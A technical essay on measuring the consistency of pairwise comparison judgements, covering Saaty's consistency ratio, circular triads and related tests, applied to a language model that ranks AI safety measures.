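The threshold of 0.10 began as an example in Saaty's 1977 paper, where he tried two tests of whether a matrix was consistent enough. The first took the square root of half the CI and accepted anything up to 1. This was far too lenient, since it would pass a CI of 2, well above the random average for any number of options. The second divided the CI by the random average, and Saaty suggested that the result should be very small, "e.g., of the order of 0.1". By 1980, in *Hierarchies and Priorities*, this had become a rule that 0.10 or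 less is acceptable.

R. W. Saaty later defended the limit by arguing that consistency should matter more than inconsistency by an order of magnitude, so on a scale from 0 to 1 inconsistency shouldn't go much above 0.10. Saaty added that the limit shouldn't be as low as 0.01, because people need some inconsistency to take in new knowledge that changes their preferences.

This isn't a very convincing argument for 0.10 in particular. The ratio can exceed 1. For example, it is about 6.1 when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a rating of 9. The point about learning, which Saaty repeated in 2013 with the remark that perfectly consistent people "would be like robots", also doesn't apply to a language model that gets each question in a separate prompt, because it can't learn from one question to the next.

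A better defence of the 0.10 limit is that judges have to answer in whole numbers. Wedley, in *Relative Measurement of the Consistency Ratio*, simulated perfectly consistent matrices and then moved each answer at random to the whole number just above or just below it. For three to nine options, the average ratio was between about 0.04 and 0.055. So a judge with perfectly coherent weights who rounded this way would have a ratio roughly half of Saaty's limit. Most such judges would fail a limit of 0.01, while 0.10 leaves some room for real error as well as rounding.

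The limit allows quite large deviations. If every answer in a five-option matrix deviated from the implied ratio by the same factor, the matrix would reach the limit at a factor of about 1.6.

One of Saaty's own examples shows that a judge can fail the consistency test and still be nearly right. *Hierarchies and Priorities* describes an experiment in which someone standing by a light compared the brightness of four chairs at different distances. The consistency ratio was 0.14, which is over the limit, but the weights were 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, close to the 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06 given by the inverse square law. In another example, Saaty's family compared six criteria for choosing his son's school and got a ratio of 0.24, but they chose a school anyway, over his objections.

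### Why 0.10 is not a significance level

A ratio of 0.10 looks like a p-value, but it doesn't mean that a random judge has a 10% chance of doing as well. It means only that the CI is a tenth of the random average. The chance of a random judge passing depends heavily on the number of options, as Wedley found from 500 random matrices of each size. Dividing his 5th-percentile CIs by the random index shows what limit a conventional 5% test would set:

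| Options | Ratio that only 5% of random matrices fall below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.63 |

With three options, more than a fifth of random matrices pass at 0.10, so passing is very weak evidence of consistency. With seven, a judge that scores 0.40 is clearly doing better than chance but still fails by a wide margin. Its answers have some structure, but Saaty's limit tests whether they are orderly enough to turn into weights.

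At the same level of carelessness, a judge is also more likely to pass with a short list than a long one. When Wedley altered consistent matrices by an average of about one and a quarter steps on the scale, 693 of 1,000 three-option matrices passed at the 0.10 cutoff, compared with 486 of 1,000 ten-option matrices.

In 1994 Saaty tightened the limit to 0.05 for three options and 0.08 for four, and kept 0.10 for five or more. The limit for four options happens to match the 5% test, but with three options about one random matrix in five would still pass. The limit for three lets the third answer differ from the product of the other two by a factor of about two, so an answer of 3 where consistency requires 6 just passes. With three options, any cut-off strict enough to be a demanding test would also fail judges for rounding, which is another reason to use at least five.

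### Missing comparisons

An AI judge may refuse to compare some pairs, which leaves missing entries in the matrix. The usual remedy is to fill them with the values that minimize λmax. These values are unique as long as the remaining answers link every option to every other, directly or through a chain. But the values are chosen to fit the judge's actual answers as closely as possible, so the completed matrix looks more consistent than the judge was.

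*Extended Consistency Analysis for Pairwise Comparison Method* (Koyun Yılmaz and Ozkir, 2018) demonstrated this with a random six-option matrix, using a simpler way to fill in missing judgements. The full matrix had a CI of 0.71. Deleting four of its 15 judgements and deriving them from the others lowered the CI to 0.53, though the remaining judgements were as random as before.

The random index therefore has to be lower too. For n options with m missing comparisons, Csató and Bozóki approximate it well by multiplying the usual index by 1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2)). For five options with two missing comparisons, simulation gives an index of 0.739 instead of 1.109. Suppose a model refuses to compare two of the ten pairs and the completed matrix has a CI of 0.09. Dividing by the ordinary 1.12 gives a ratio of 0.08, which passes, but dividing by 0.739 gives 0.12, which fails.

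The random index also depends on which comparisons are missing, though less than on how many. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) gives an example with four options in which the two missing pairs share no option. Using only the number of missing pairs gives a random index of 0.306 and a consistency ratio of 0.093. Accounting for which pairs are missing lowers the index to 0.265 and raises the ratio to 0.107.

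With adjusted values, a tester can also check the ratio while answers are still coming in. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) suggests this as a way to catch mistakes early. In Csató and Bozóki's example, a person comparing six summer houses gave a seventh answer that made the adjusted ratio jump, while the unadjusted ratio stayed below 0.10 throughout. With a language model, such a jump might come from a contradiction or from a program misreading "1/5" as "5".

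## When the ratio and transitivity disagree

The 3, 3, 3 trio failed Saaty's check without containing a circle. Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden (2002), in *Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method*, pointed out that a matrix can also pass even though its answers contradict one another. Both can happen because the consistency index doesn't measure whether a deviation disrupts the order.

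### A circle that passes

Suppose a judge rates evaluations twice as important as security, security twice as important as interpretability, and interpretability twice as important as evaluations. These three ratings form a cycle, but its other ratings don't. It rates each of those measures 3 times as important as incident reporting and 6 times as important as transparency reports, and incident reporting twice as important as transparency reports.

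| | Evaluations | Security | Interpretability | Incident reporting | Transparency reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Security** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Interpretability** | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Incident reporting** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Transparency reports** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The top three must have equal weights, x, because their positions in the matrix are interchangeable. If incident reporting has weight r, transparency reports have weight r/2, because every entry in the bottom row is half the entry above it. The evaluations row of Aw = λmax·w then becomes 3.5x + 6r = λmax·x, and the incident reporting row becomes x + 2r = λmax·r. These give (λmax − 3.5)(λmax − 2) = 6, and the larger solution is 5.312. The CI is 0.312/4 = 0.078, and the consistency ratio is 0.078/1.12 = 0.07.

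So the judge passes, with weights of 0.290 for each of the top three, 0.087 for incident reporting and 0.044 for transparency reports. The judge expressed a preference on every pair, but someone who saw only the ratio and the weights would think it was indifferent between the top three. The tie is also fragile, because evaluations would have come first if the judge had rated them 7 times as important as transparency reports instead of 6.

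The circle passes because the CI averages the deviations over all ten pairs. On the three pairs in the circle, the weights imply a ratio of 1 and the judge gave 2, so each pair adds 0.25 to the sum of deviations. The other seven pairs together add only about 0.03. Dividing the total, 0.78, by ten gives the CI of 0.078. With a longer list, the same circle produces a lower consistency ratio because there are more pairs to divide by and the random index is higher. The table shows this circle with different numbers of options below it, all rated consistently.

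| Options | Pairs | λmax | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.500 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.386 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.312 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.260 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 21 | 7.223 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 36 | 9.173 | 0.01 |

It makes no difference how far below the circle the extra options are, so a tester could turn a fail into a pass by adding two obviously unimportant measures to the list.

With three or four options, a circle of whole-number answers always fails. The weakest preference on the scale is 2, so the lowest ratio a circle can produce is 0.43 with three options and 0.14 with four. With five or more options, circles can pass, and stronger circles can pass in longer lists. A circle in which each measure is 3 times as important as the next passes in a list of seven options, and one in which each is 4 times as important passes in a list of nine. Both have ratios of about 0.08.

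Averaging makes this worse, because a cell that holds the geometric mean of many answers can take values between 1 and 2. Even three options can then form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and still pass the consistency ratio test, provided each preference has a strength of no more than about 1.4.

Long lists still have an advantage, because a random judge rarely passes the ratio test on a long list. But they also need a separate count of circles. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency (ζ) uses such a count, and *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the coefficient to answers with ties.

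### A perfect order that fails

A judge could rank the five measures in a perfectly transitive order and rate each one 3 times as important as every measure below it.

| | Evaluations | Security | Interpretability | Incident reporting | Transparency reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Security** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Interpretability** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
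| **Incident reporting** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Transparency reports** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

All ten trios are transitive, but λmax is 5.499 and the consistency ratio is 0.111, so the judge fails Saaty's 0.10 limit. The judge rated each priority 3 times as important as the next. Over four steps, that would make evaluations 81 times as important as transparency reports, but the judge rated them only 3 times as important. The weights are still in the right order, at 0.400, 0.258, 0.166, 0.107 and 0.069.

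Few people would answer like this, but the same matrix results when a judge only names winners and a program enters a fixed ratio α for every win, as in *Not All Criteria Matter*. In a perfect order of n measures, each weight is α^(−2/n) times the one above it, because each measure has one win fewer and one loss more than the measure ranked just above it. A win multiplies the product of a row by α and a loss divides it by α, so the products of neighbouring rows differ by a factor of α². Their nth roots, which give the weights, therefore differ by a factor of α^(2/n). Taking nth roots normally only approximates the eigenvector for lists this long, but the result is exact for a perfect order. With α = 3 and five measures, each weight is 64% of the one above.

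The weights are in the right order whatever α is, but the consistency ratio depends heavily on it:

| Ratio entered for each win (α) | λmax | Consistency ratio | Top weight ÷ bottom weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.195 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.499 | 0.11 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.112 | 0.25 | 13.1 |
| 9 | 7.201 | 0.49 | 33.6 |

The judge's answers are identical in all four rows. Whether the judge passes and how far apart the top and bottom weights are both depend on α, which the programmer chose. The length of the list barely matters here. With α = 3, a perfect order has a ratio between 0.11 and 0.12 for anything from three to nine options. A longer list reduces a circle's effect on the ratio, but in a perfect order each added option brings new comparisons whose sizes conflict.

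Entering 2 for every win lets a perfect order pass, but it also lets circles pass. If the top three of five measures form a circle and the judge's other choices are all in order, entering 2 for each win gives a ratio of 0.08. That is a better score than a perfectly ordered judge gets when the program enters 3 for each win.

Changing the cut-off would not separate circular judges from transitive ones, even with only three options. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a factor of 2, has a ratio of 0.43. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by a factor of 9, has a higher ratio, 0.48, despite ranking the options in a perfect order. The ratio can be much higher still when a transitive judge's ratings are uneven. If a judge rates A 9 times as important as B, B 9 times as important as C, and A only twice as important as C, the ratio is 1.49, well above the average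 for random answers.

### When the choice of α changes the ranking

When the answers form a perfect order, α affects the consistency ratio and the spread of the weights, but not the ranking. When the answers contain ties or circles, α can affect the ranking too. Calvo and Mazurek (2026) studied the effect of strengthening every preference by the same power while keeping its direction, in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*.

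One of their examples has five options, which can be translated into five safety measures. The judge rates evaluations above transparency reports but equal to security, interpretability and incident reporting. It rates transparency reports above those last three, which it rates equal to one another. If the program enters 2 for each preference, transparency reports come first, with a weight of 0.262 against 0.241 for evaluations, and the consistency ratio is about 0.05. If it enters 9 for the same preferences, evaluations come first, by 0.424 to 0.319.

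Calvo and Mazurek then generated 5,000 random patterns of answers for each number of options, with a win, a loss and a tie equally likely on every pair. They entered 2 for each win and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings they got by entering 3 to 9 instead. The table covers only the matrices with a consistency ratio below 0.10 when wins were entered as 2.

| Options | Passing matrices whose ranking changed at some higher strength |
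|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 26.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% |
| 7 | 77.6% |
| 9 | 94.2% |

First place changed less often, in 6.8% of all five-option matrices and 15.5% of all nine-option ones. These figures probably overstate the risk for a sensible judge, because random answers contain many ties and contradictions, and a judge with a perfect order would never be affected. But Calvo and Mazurek also found the problem outside random matrices, in six items from a NASA comparison of equipment for a lunar space station. The manual used 2 for each preference, which gave a ratio of 0.08. Using 6 instead swapped the third and fourth items.

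The geometric mean of each row avoids this. Raising every answer to the same power raises every row's mean to that power too, so their order doesn't change. With a fixed α, ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by wins minus losses, so the choice of α doesn't affect the ranking. For a judge that only names winners, this is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean to the eigenvector, at least for the ranking, though the sizes of the weights still depend on α.

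### When the weights overrule the answers

When the judge gives its own numbers, the eigenvector can also rank measures differently from a perfectly transitive order. Suppose the judge rates evaluations twice as important as each of the other four measures. It rates security four times as important as each of the remaining three, and rates those three as equal. The judge prefers evaluations in every comparison, its preferences contain no circles, and the consistency ratio is 0.05. But the weights are 0.349 for security, 0.320 for evaluations and 0.110 for each of the others, so security ranks first.

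Security ranks above evaluations because of the indirect comparisons. The judge rated evaluations twice as important as interpretability and security 4 times as important, which suggests that security is twice as important as evaluations. The comparisons with incident reporting and transparency reports suggest the same. The judge's direct answer favors evaluations over security, but it is only one comparison against three. If only one of the three lowest-ranked measures were on the list, evaluations would come first.

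In *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, Bana e Costa and Vansnick argue that a method for helping people decide shouldn't overrule them in this way when it could avoid doing so. They propose a two-part condition of order preservation. If the judge prefers A to B, A should get the higher weight. If the judge prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's weight to D's.

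Their main example breaks only the second part. A person compares five options and rates the first 5 times as important as the fourth, and the fourth 7 times as important as the fifth. The eigenvector gives the five options weights of 0.426, 0.281, 0.165, 0.101 and 0.027. The first weight is 4.2 times the fourth, but the fourth is only 3.7 times the fifth, so the stronger preference has the smaller ratio. Weights of 0.385, 0.275, 0.195, 0.125 and 0.020 would have preserved both the order of the options and the order of the preference strengths. The consistency ratio is 0.05, so under AHP the person has no reason to revisit the answers.

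In another of their examples, no weights could satisfy the condition. The person rates the first option 5 times the third, the second 3 times the fourth, the third 3 times the fourth, and the first twice the second. Preserving the order of these strengths requires w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄ and w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂. Multiplying the two inequalities gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which is impossible. Yet this matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.03, lower than the 0.05 of the matrix for which suitable weights exist. Bana e Costa and Vansnick conclude that the ratio can't detect whether suitable weights exist, and judging by these two matrices, they are right.

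They also found five violations in one of Saaty's own examples, a comparison of the wealth of seven countries with a ratio of 0.08. Saaty had used it to show that AHP's weights come close to real figures for national product, and they do. Apparently weights can be accurate overall even when they put some preferences in the wrong order.

AHP's defenders mostly accept the examples but reject the order preservation condition. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, write that AHP deliberately permits "a modicum of intransitivity", and that when answers are inconsistent, preferring A to B need not mean that A gets the higher weight. The condition uses only the direct answers, and they argue that these are only part of the evidence. Squaring the matrix adds up the comparisons that go through one intermediate option, cubing it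 adds up those that go through two, and the weights converge to the eigenvector as the chains of comparisons get longer.

In *A Systemic Rebuttal to the Criticism of Using the Eigenvector*, Garuti Anderlini, Salomon and Spencer González reworked the five-option example. They found that changing the 7 to a 3 removes the violation they were discussing and changes no weight by as much as 0.02. They ask why a person should have to revise an answer for so small a difference.

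This is a fair point about the sizes of the weights, but it doesn't settle what to do when the order of the options changes. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give an example in which a person rates option B twice as important as option A, but the eigenvector puts A first, by 0.341 to 0.313. The consistency ratio is 0.07. If the person deletes a third option, B moves into first place. Ishizaka and Siraj blame the person's inconsistent answers and say that Bana e Costa and Vansnick were wrong to blame the eigenvector. The inconsistent answers and the eigenvector both seem to be needed for a violation. Perfectly consistent answers would rule one out, but in the five-option example a different method would have avoided one without changing any answers.

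The argument from indirect evidence is weaker when testing an AI judge than when a person is making a decision. Three indirect answers can correct a direct one only if all four reflect the same set of priority weights, which a language model may not have. A sensible precaution is to list every pair on which the calculated weights and the judge's direct answer disagree, and to be wary of the ranking if the top two options form one of those pairs.

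### What the ratio was built to judge

The best defence of Saaty's index is that it was meant to show whether a set of answers is good enough to produce reliable weights, not to test order. Garuti, who co-wrote the reply about the five-option example, develops this defence in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP and a Response to Criticism* (2018).

The criticism that prompted it involves three bars of equal length. A person correctly judges two of the pairs equal, but says that the first bar is twice as long as the third. Anyone can see that this is wrong, yet the consistency ratio is only 0.05. Garuti answers that the single mistake matters less than its effect on the weights, which come out as 0.413, 0.328 and 0.260 instead of a third each. To measure how far apart two sets of weights a and b are, he uses a compatibility index:

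G = ½ × the sum, over all options, of (a_i + b_i) × min(a_i, b_i)/max(a_i, b_i).

Identical weights score 1. Garuti treats 0.90 as the threshold for compatible weights and 0.85 as an acceptable minimum. The bars score 0.857, so on this view the mistake was small enough that it should pass the ratio test. The score is only just above the minimum, and the thresholds are themselves a matter of judgement, but the general argument doesn't depend on them.

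The circular matrix scores well on the same index. If a judge had called the top three measures equal and otherwise given the same answers, its weights would have been 0.286 for each of the three, 0.095 for incident reporting and 0.048 for transparency reports. The circular judge's weights have a G of 0.98 against these. The circularity therefore does almost no harm if someone is dividing a budget in proportion to the weights, provided that the three measures really are about equally important. But the weights are useless to someone who can fund only one measure, and that person could not tell this from the low ratio.

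Garuti also defends the index's greater tolerance for error in larger matrices, because a longer list has more correct answers to offset a bad one. With nine equal options, a person can rate one of them 8 times as important as another and the ratio is still only 0.04, and G is 0.892, better than for the three bars. This defense works for an isolated mistake, but not for a circle of three. There, the contradictory answers cancel out, so the weights look fine in a longer list even though the judge is no closer to having a first choice.

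With 15 equal options, one answer of 50 still produces an acceptable ratio of 0.10, but G falls to 0.797, which is too low even by Garuti's standards. He therefore advises against matrices with more than nine options, and suggests that the limit of 0.10 may be too lax, with 0.06 or 0.07 more suitable above three options. A limit of 0.06 would catch the five-measure circle but miss the same circle with six measures, so the order still needs to be checked under a stricter limit.

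Garuti calls the index "just a thermometer not a goal", and gives an example of why aiming for a low value can be a mistake. If the person says that the first bar is twice as long as each of the other two, and that those two are equal, the ratio improves from 0.05 to a perfect 0, but the weights get worse and G drops to 0.715.

### Two proposed replacements

*Weak Consistency* (Jandová and Talašová, 2013) replaces the ratio with a rule. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. If it rates two options equal, it must give both the same rating against every other option. The rule implies transitivity and is easy to check by eye. When the options are sorted from most to least important, the numbers above the diagonal of the comparison matrix must never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom, and tied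 options must have matching rows and columns.

The rule correctly passes the five-measure matrix with a perfect order and fails the one with a circle. In one of Jandová and Talašová's examples, a six-option matrix with a perfect order has a ratio of about 0.12, so it fails Saaty's check but satisfies theirs. Their other example, a four-option matrix with a ratio of 0.04, is less convincing. They present it as a case where the person contradicted the order of preference but still passed Saaty's check. The person rated the second option 3 times the third, the third twice the fourth, and the second only twice the fourth. Those strengths are inconsistent with each other, but the direct answers must form a perfect order because a four-option matrix with a circle can't pass Saaty's check.

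Weak consistency has two drawbacks for testing a language model. It is pass-or-fail, so a judge that answers 4 where the rule requires 5 fails just as one with circular preferences does, and with 35 trios on a seven-measure list, few noisy judges would pass. It also allows gross exaggeration. A judge that rates A 9 times B, B 9 times C and A 9 times C satisfies the rule, although its first two answers imply 81 for the third. Weak consistency can therefore supplement the consistency ratio, but passing it doesn't show that the weights are reliable.

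Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, proposes a test that calculates weights separately for every set of three options and counts how often two options rank in the opposite order from their ranking when all options are weighted together. Bose calls these preference reversals. The test uses the share of possible reversals that occur and the size of the largest one.

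Bose compared the reversal test with the consistency ratio by simulating 20,000 matrices of each size from 4 to 12 options. Bose built each matrix from the ratios of random weights, then imitated human error by replacing every ratio with one of the five nearest values on Saaty's scale, chosen at random. The reversal test classified 97% of the matrices correctly, while the consistency ratio classified only 50% correctly.

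That gap is much less impressive than it looks, because Bose used the new test's own inputs to decide which matrices were really consistent. A clustering algorithm sorted the matrices into two groups using the same two reversal measures, and Bose labelled the group with fewer reversals consistent. The consistency ratio isn't calculated from those measures, so it was at a disadvantage. The simulation shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which is better.

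In Bose's simulation, the consistency ratio passed only 8.5% of the matrices overall, and fewer than 1% of those with 11 or 12 options, although each had started from a coherent set of weights. Bose's abstract reports that the ratio wrongly rejected 5.5% of consistent matrices, but the conclusion gives 85.5%, and the tables support the higher figure. The simulated errors were large, so these results don't fairly represent a careful judge. But they suggest that a long list can fail because of many moderate errors in how strongly the judge prefers one option to another, even when the same list would pass with a circular preference instead.

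The reversal test doesn't detect circles reliably either. Bose gives a pair of six-option matrices on which the two tests disagree. The reversal test passes one of them, with a probability of being consistent above 0.9999, even though it contains a circle in which option D beats A, A beats E, and E beats D. It fails the other, which has no complete circle, only a loop that includes a tie.

The reversal test would detect no problem in the circular matrix of safety measures. Evaluations, security and interpretability have equal weights in the full set, so they have no order for a trio to reverse.

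## Counting circular triads

Counting the circular triads in a judge's comparisons takes less work than calculating a consistency ratio. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out the method in 1940. It uses only the number of comparisons each option won and ignores how strongly the judge preferred each option.

### From wins to circles

Without ties, a trio can come out in only two ways. Either one option beats both of the others, which makes the trio transitive, or each option wins once and the three form a circular triad. An option with s wins comes top in s(s − 1)/2 trios, one for every pair of options it beats. Adding these up over all the options counts each transitive trio exactly once, and the remaining trios are circles:

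T = C(n,3) − the sum, over all options, of C(s_i,2).

Here T is the number of circular triads, C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of trios, and C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2.

In the five-measure matrix that passed Saaty's check despite containing a circular triad, evaluations, security and interpretability win three comparisons each, incident reporting wins one and transparency reports win none. Each of the top three beats both other measures in three of the ten trios, so the number of circular triads is T = 10 − 9 = 1.

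Longer circles don't need a separate search, because each one contains a circle of three. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the result between A and C completes a smaller circle. If C wins, the circle is A, B, C, and if A wins, it is A, C, D. So if T is 0, the answers form a perfect order. *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* (Iida, 2009) gives a quicker test for a perfect order: the numbers of wins must be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, with none repeated.

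T is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. If one option has at least two more wins than another, shifting a win from the first to the second lowers the number of transitive trios. This can continue until no two options differ by more than one win. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* uses this argument to prove Kendall and Babington Smith's formulas for the maximum:

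- (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd;
- (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even.

The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T_max. With five options, T_max is 5, so the matrix with one circular triad has ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

### What a coin-flipper would score

If a judge flips a coin for every pair of n items, each trio has eight equally likely results, two of which are circular, so the judge averages C(n,3)/4 circular triads. The chance that it produces a perfect order is n! (the number of possible orders) divided by 2 to the power of the number of pairs.

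| Options | Trios | Most circles possible | Coin-flipper's average | Chance that a coin-flipper has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 0.24% |

With three or four options, even a perfect order is weak evidence that the judge has an underlying ranking. Five options are slightly too few, because a judge choosing at random produces a perfect order more than one time in ten. With seven, a perfect order is very unlikely to occur by chance.

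ζ is easy to misread, because 0 is the worst possible score and not the score of a random judge. A coin-flipper averages 0.5 with five options and 0.375 with seven. Kendall and Babington Smith's own data show the problem. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, which describes a function for this test in the statistical software R, reproduces their results for a dog that chose between six foods, two at a time. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. That gives 20 − 15 = 5 circles out of a possible 8, and ζ = 0.375. The documentation describes this as "moderate consistency", but 5 is exactly the coin-flipper's average, and a coin-flipper would do at least as well 51% of the time.

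The R function calculates exact probabilities for short lists. By default it tests for a difference from chance in either direction. To test whether a judge is more consistent than chance, a tester should set the alternative to "less", meaning fewer circular triads.

This comparison with chance has a practical advantage over Saaty's when the tester collects many answers for each pair. Averaging those answers makes a random judge look consistent on the consistency ratio. Recording the majority choice for each pair avoids this problem when counting triads, because a random judge's majority is still equally likely to favor either option, once ties are set aside.

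### Iida's test

Food scientists and others who run tasting panels have long used this test to check their tasters. Iida introduced it to AHP in *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* (2009), as a check to run before calculating weights. The eigenvector method produces weights from any matrix, however circular, so getting weights does not show that the options have an order.

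The procedure is to count the entries above 1 in each row, calculate T, and compare it with a limit. At the 5% level, Iida allows one circle for six options, three for seven, seven for eight and 13 for nine. Iida recommends the looser 10% level because human decision-making is "essentially ambiguous". At that level, the limits are one circle for five options, two for six, five for seven, nine for eight and 15 for nine.

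Iida's limit of one circular triad for five options is too generous. Iida gives its probability as 0.117, but that is the chance that a judge choosing at random produces no circular triads. The chance of producing at most one is 0.234. The five-measure matrix with one circular triad therefore passes Iida's test at the 10% level, although nearly a quarter of judges choosing at random would also pass.

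Long lists pose a different problem, because a judge can pass the test despite many circular triads. With nine options, a judge can have 13 circular triads, a ζ of 0.57, and still pass at the 5% level. That is good evidence that the judge isn't choosing at random, but a ranking with 13 circular triads may still be a poor basis for spending money.

How a tester explains a judge's failure depends on what the tester assumes. Tasting panels assume that the samples have an order, so many circular triads suggest a poor taster. Iida instead assumes for AHP that the person is competent, so many circular triads suggest that the options have no single order. Neither assumption is safe for a language model ranking safety measures, because the model may be a poor judge and the measures may have no single order.

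Iida repeats three explanations from Kendall and Babington Smith for circles that remain after rechecking. The options may be too close for the judge to tell apart, the property being judged may not vary along a single scale, or several factors may influence the judge at once. The judge that weighed severity, urgency and cost by majority is an example of the third, and a more precise question might remove its circles. Rewording the question would help less when the options are too close to tell apart, since they may deserve a tie.

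### Ties

The formula for T assumes that every comparison has a winner. If the judge can answer "equal", a trio can be inconsistent without forming a circle. If the judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, it should rate A equal to C. If it rates A equal to B and B above C, it should rate A above C.

In 1993, Jensen and Hicks studied how the number of circular triads relates to the inconsistency of an AHP matrix. They proposed a version of ζ that allows ties and recommended it as a supplement to Saaty's ratio. They didn't establish how inconsistent a set of answers with ties can be, which is needed to put the score on a fixed scale.

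*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* gives that maximum. With up to six options, every trio can be inconsistent at once, and with seven, 33 of the 35 can be. The generalized coefficient is 1 minus the number of inconsistent trios divided by this maximum. The win formula no longer works, so a program has to check each trio, but nine options make only 84 trios. Scores on the two coefficients aren't comparable. The matrix with one circle has no ties, yet it scores 0.8 on the original coefficient and 0.9 on the generalized one, because the maximum is 10 instead of 5.

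A significance test is harder to extend because nobody can say how often a random judge would answer "equal". Iida points out that the chance is 1/17 if the judge picks at random from Saaty's full scale, 1/9 if it uses only the odd numbers and their reciprocals, and 1/3 if a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely.

Iida removes the ties before testing. The tester merges two tied options if they have the same result against every other option. Otherwise, the tester asks the judge to reconsider, and drops one of them if the conflict remains. Iida tries this on an eight-option matrix from Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden, which has a consistency ratio of about 0.05 but contains contradictions. Merging options and revising one answer leaves three options with no circle, so the matrix passes. But a judge that flips coins would pass with three options 75% of the time. Iida also shows that the matrix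 would have failed if the judge had revised a different answer to resolve the same conflict. For a language model, it seems better to keep the ties and count the inconsistent trios.

### Missing comparisons

If the judge has not compared every pair, the number of wins is misleading, because some options have had fewer chances to win. Pokharel and colleagues use only the trios in which the judge answered all three comparisons. They take the share of those trios that are circular and rescale it:

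estimated ζ = 1 − (circles found ÷ complete trios) × C(n,3)/T_max.

Suppose a model comparing seven measures refuses to judge three pairs, no two of which share a measure. Each missing pair makes five trios incomplete, leaving 20 of the 35 complete. If two of the 20 are circular, the circular rate is 0.1. The rescaling factor is 35/14 = 2.5, so the estimated ζ is 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75.

The method also works when the tester leaves out pairs on purpose to save money, but only for long lists. A trio is complete only if all three of its pairs are in the sample, so sampling 40% of the pairs gives about 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the trios. That is about 260 trios with 30 options, but only about two with seven, which is far too few. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a noisy judge with 30 options and a ζ of about 0.86. The average estimate was close to the true value even when the sample contained only 20%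 of the pairs, although individual estimates varied more.

The estimate is unbiased only if a pair's absence is unrelated to the answer the judge would have given. Random sampling guarantees this, but refusals may depend on the answer. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge that compares evenly spaced options and errs more often on close pairs. Nearly all of its circular triads came from options near each other in the ranking. If a model refused its closest comparisons, the triads most likely to be circular would be left out, and its estimated ζ would be too high.

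### What ζ leaves out

ζ uses only the winner of each comparison, so it can't distinguish a circle of slight preferences from a circle of extreme ones. Three options in a circle have a ζ of 0 whether each preference is a 2 or a 9, though the consistency ratio is far higher for the 9s. A judge whose answers contain no circles has a ζ of 1 even if the sizes of those answers conflict badly, so a tester who needs weights as well as an order still has to calculate the consistency ratio.

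ζ also takes no account of where a circle is. If evaluations and security are clearly first and second, and the other three measures form a circle, the wins are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. T is again 1 and ζ is again 0.8, but this judge has a clear first choice, while the judge with a circle at the top has none.

Errors also differ in how much they lower ζ. Suppose a judge's answers put seven measures in a perfect order, and one answer is then reversed. If the two measures are neighbours, they trade places and no circle appears. If they are first and last, each of the five measures between them completes a circle, and ζ falls to 0.64. A reversal between distant options therefore lowers ζ more than one between neighbours. This is probably appropriate, but it means that five circles may come from one odd answer.

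### Finding the circles

A list of the circles shows which answers are involved. Nishizawa (1995) proposed a method for locating circles of three in a version of AHP that records only winners, and with nine options or fewer a program can simply check every trio:

```
# beats[i][j] is true if the judge chose i over j
function list_circles(beats):
    circles = empty list
    for each trio i < j < k:
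        if beats[i][j] and beats[j][k] and beats[k][i]:
            add (i, j, k) to circles
        if beats[i][k] and beats[k][j] and beats[j][i]:
            add (i, k, j) to circles
    return circles
```

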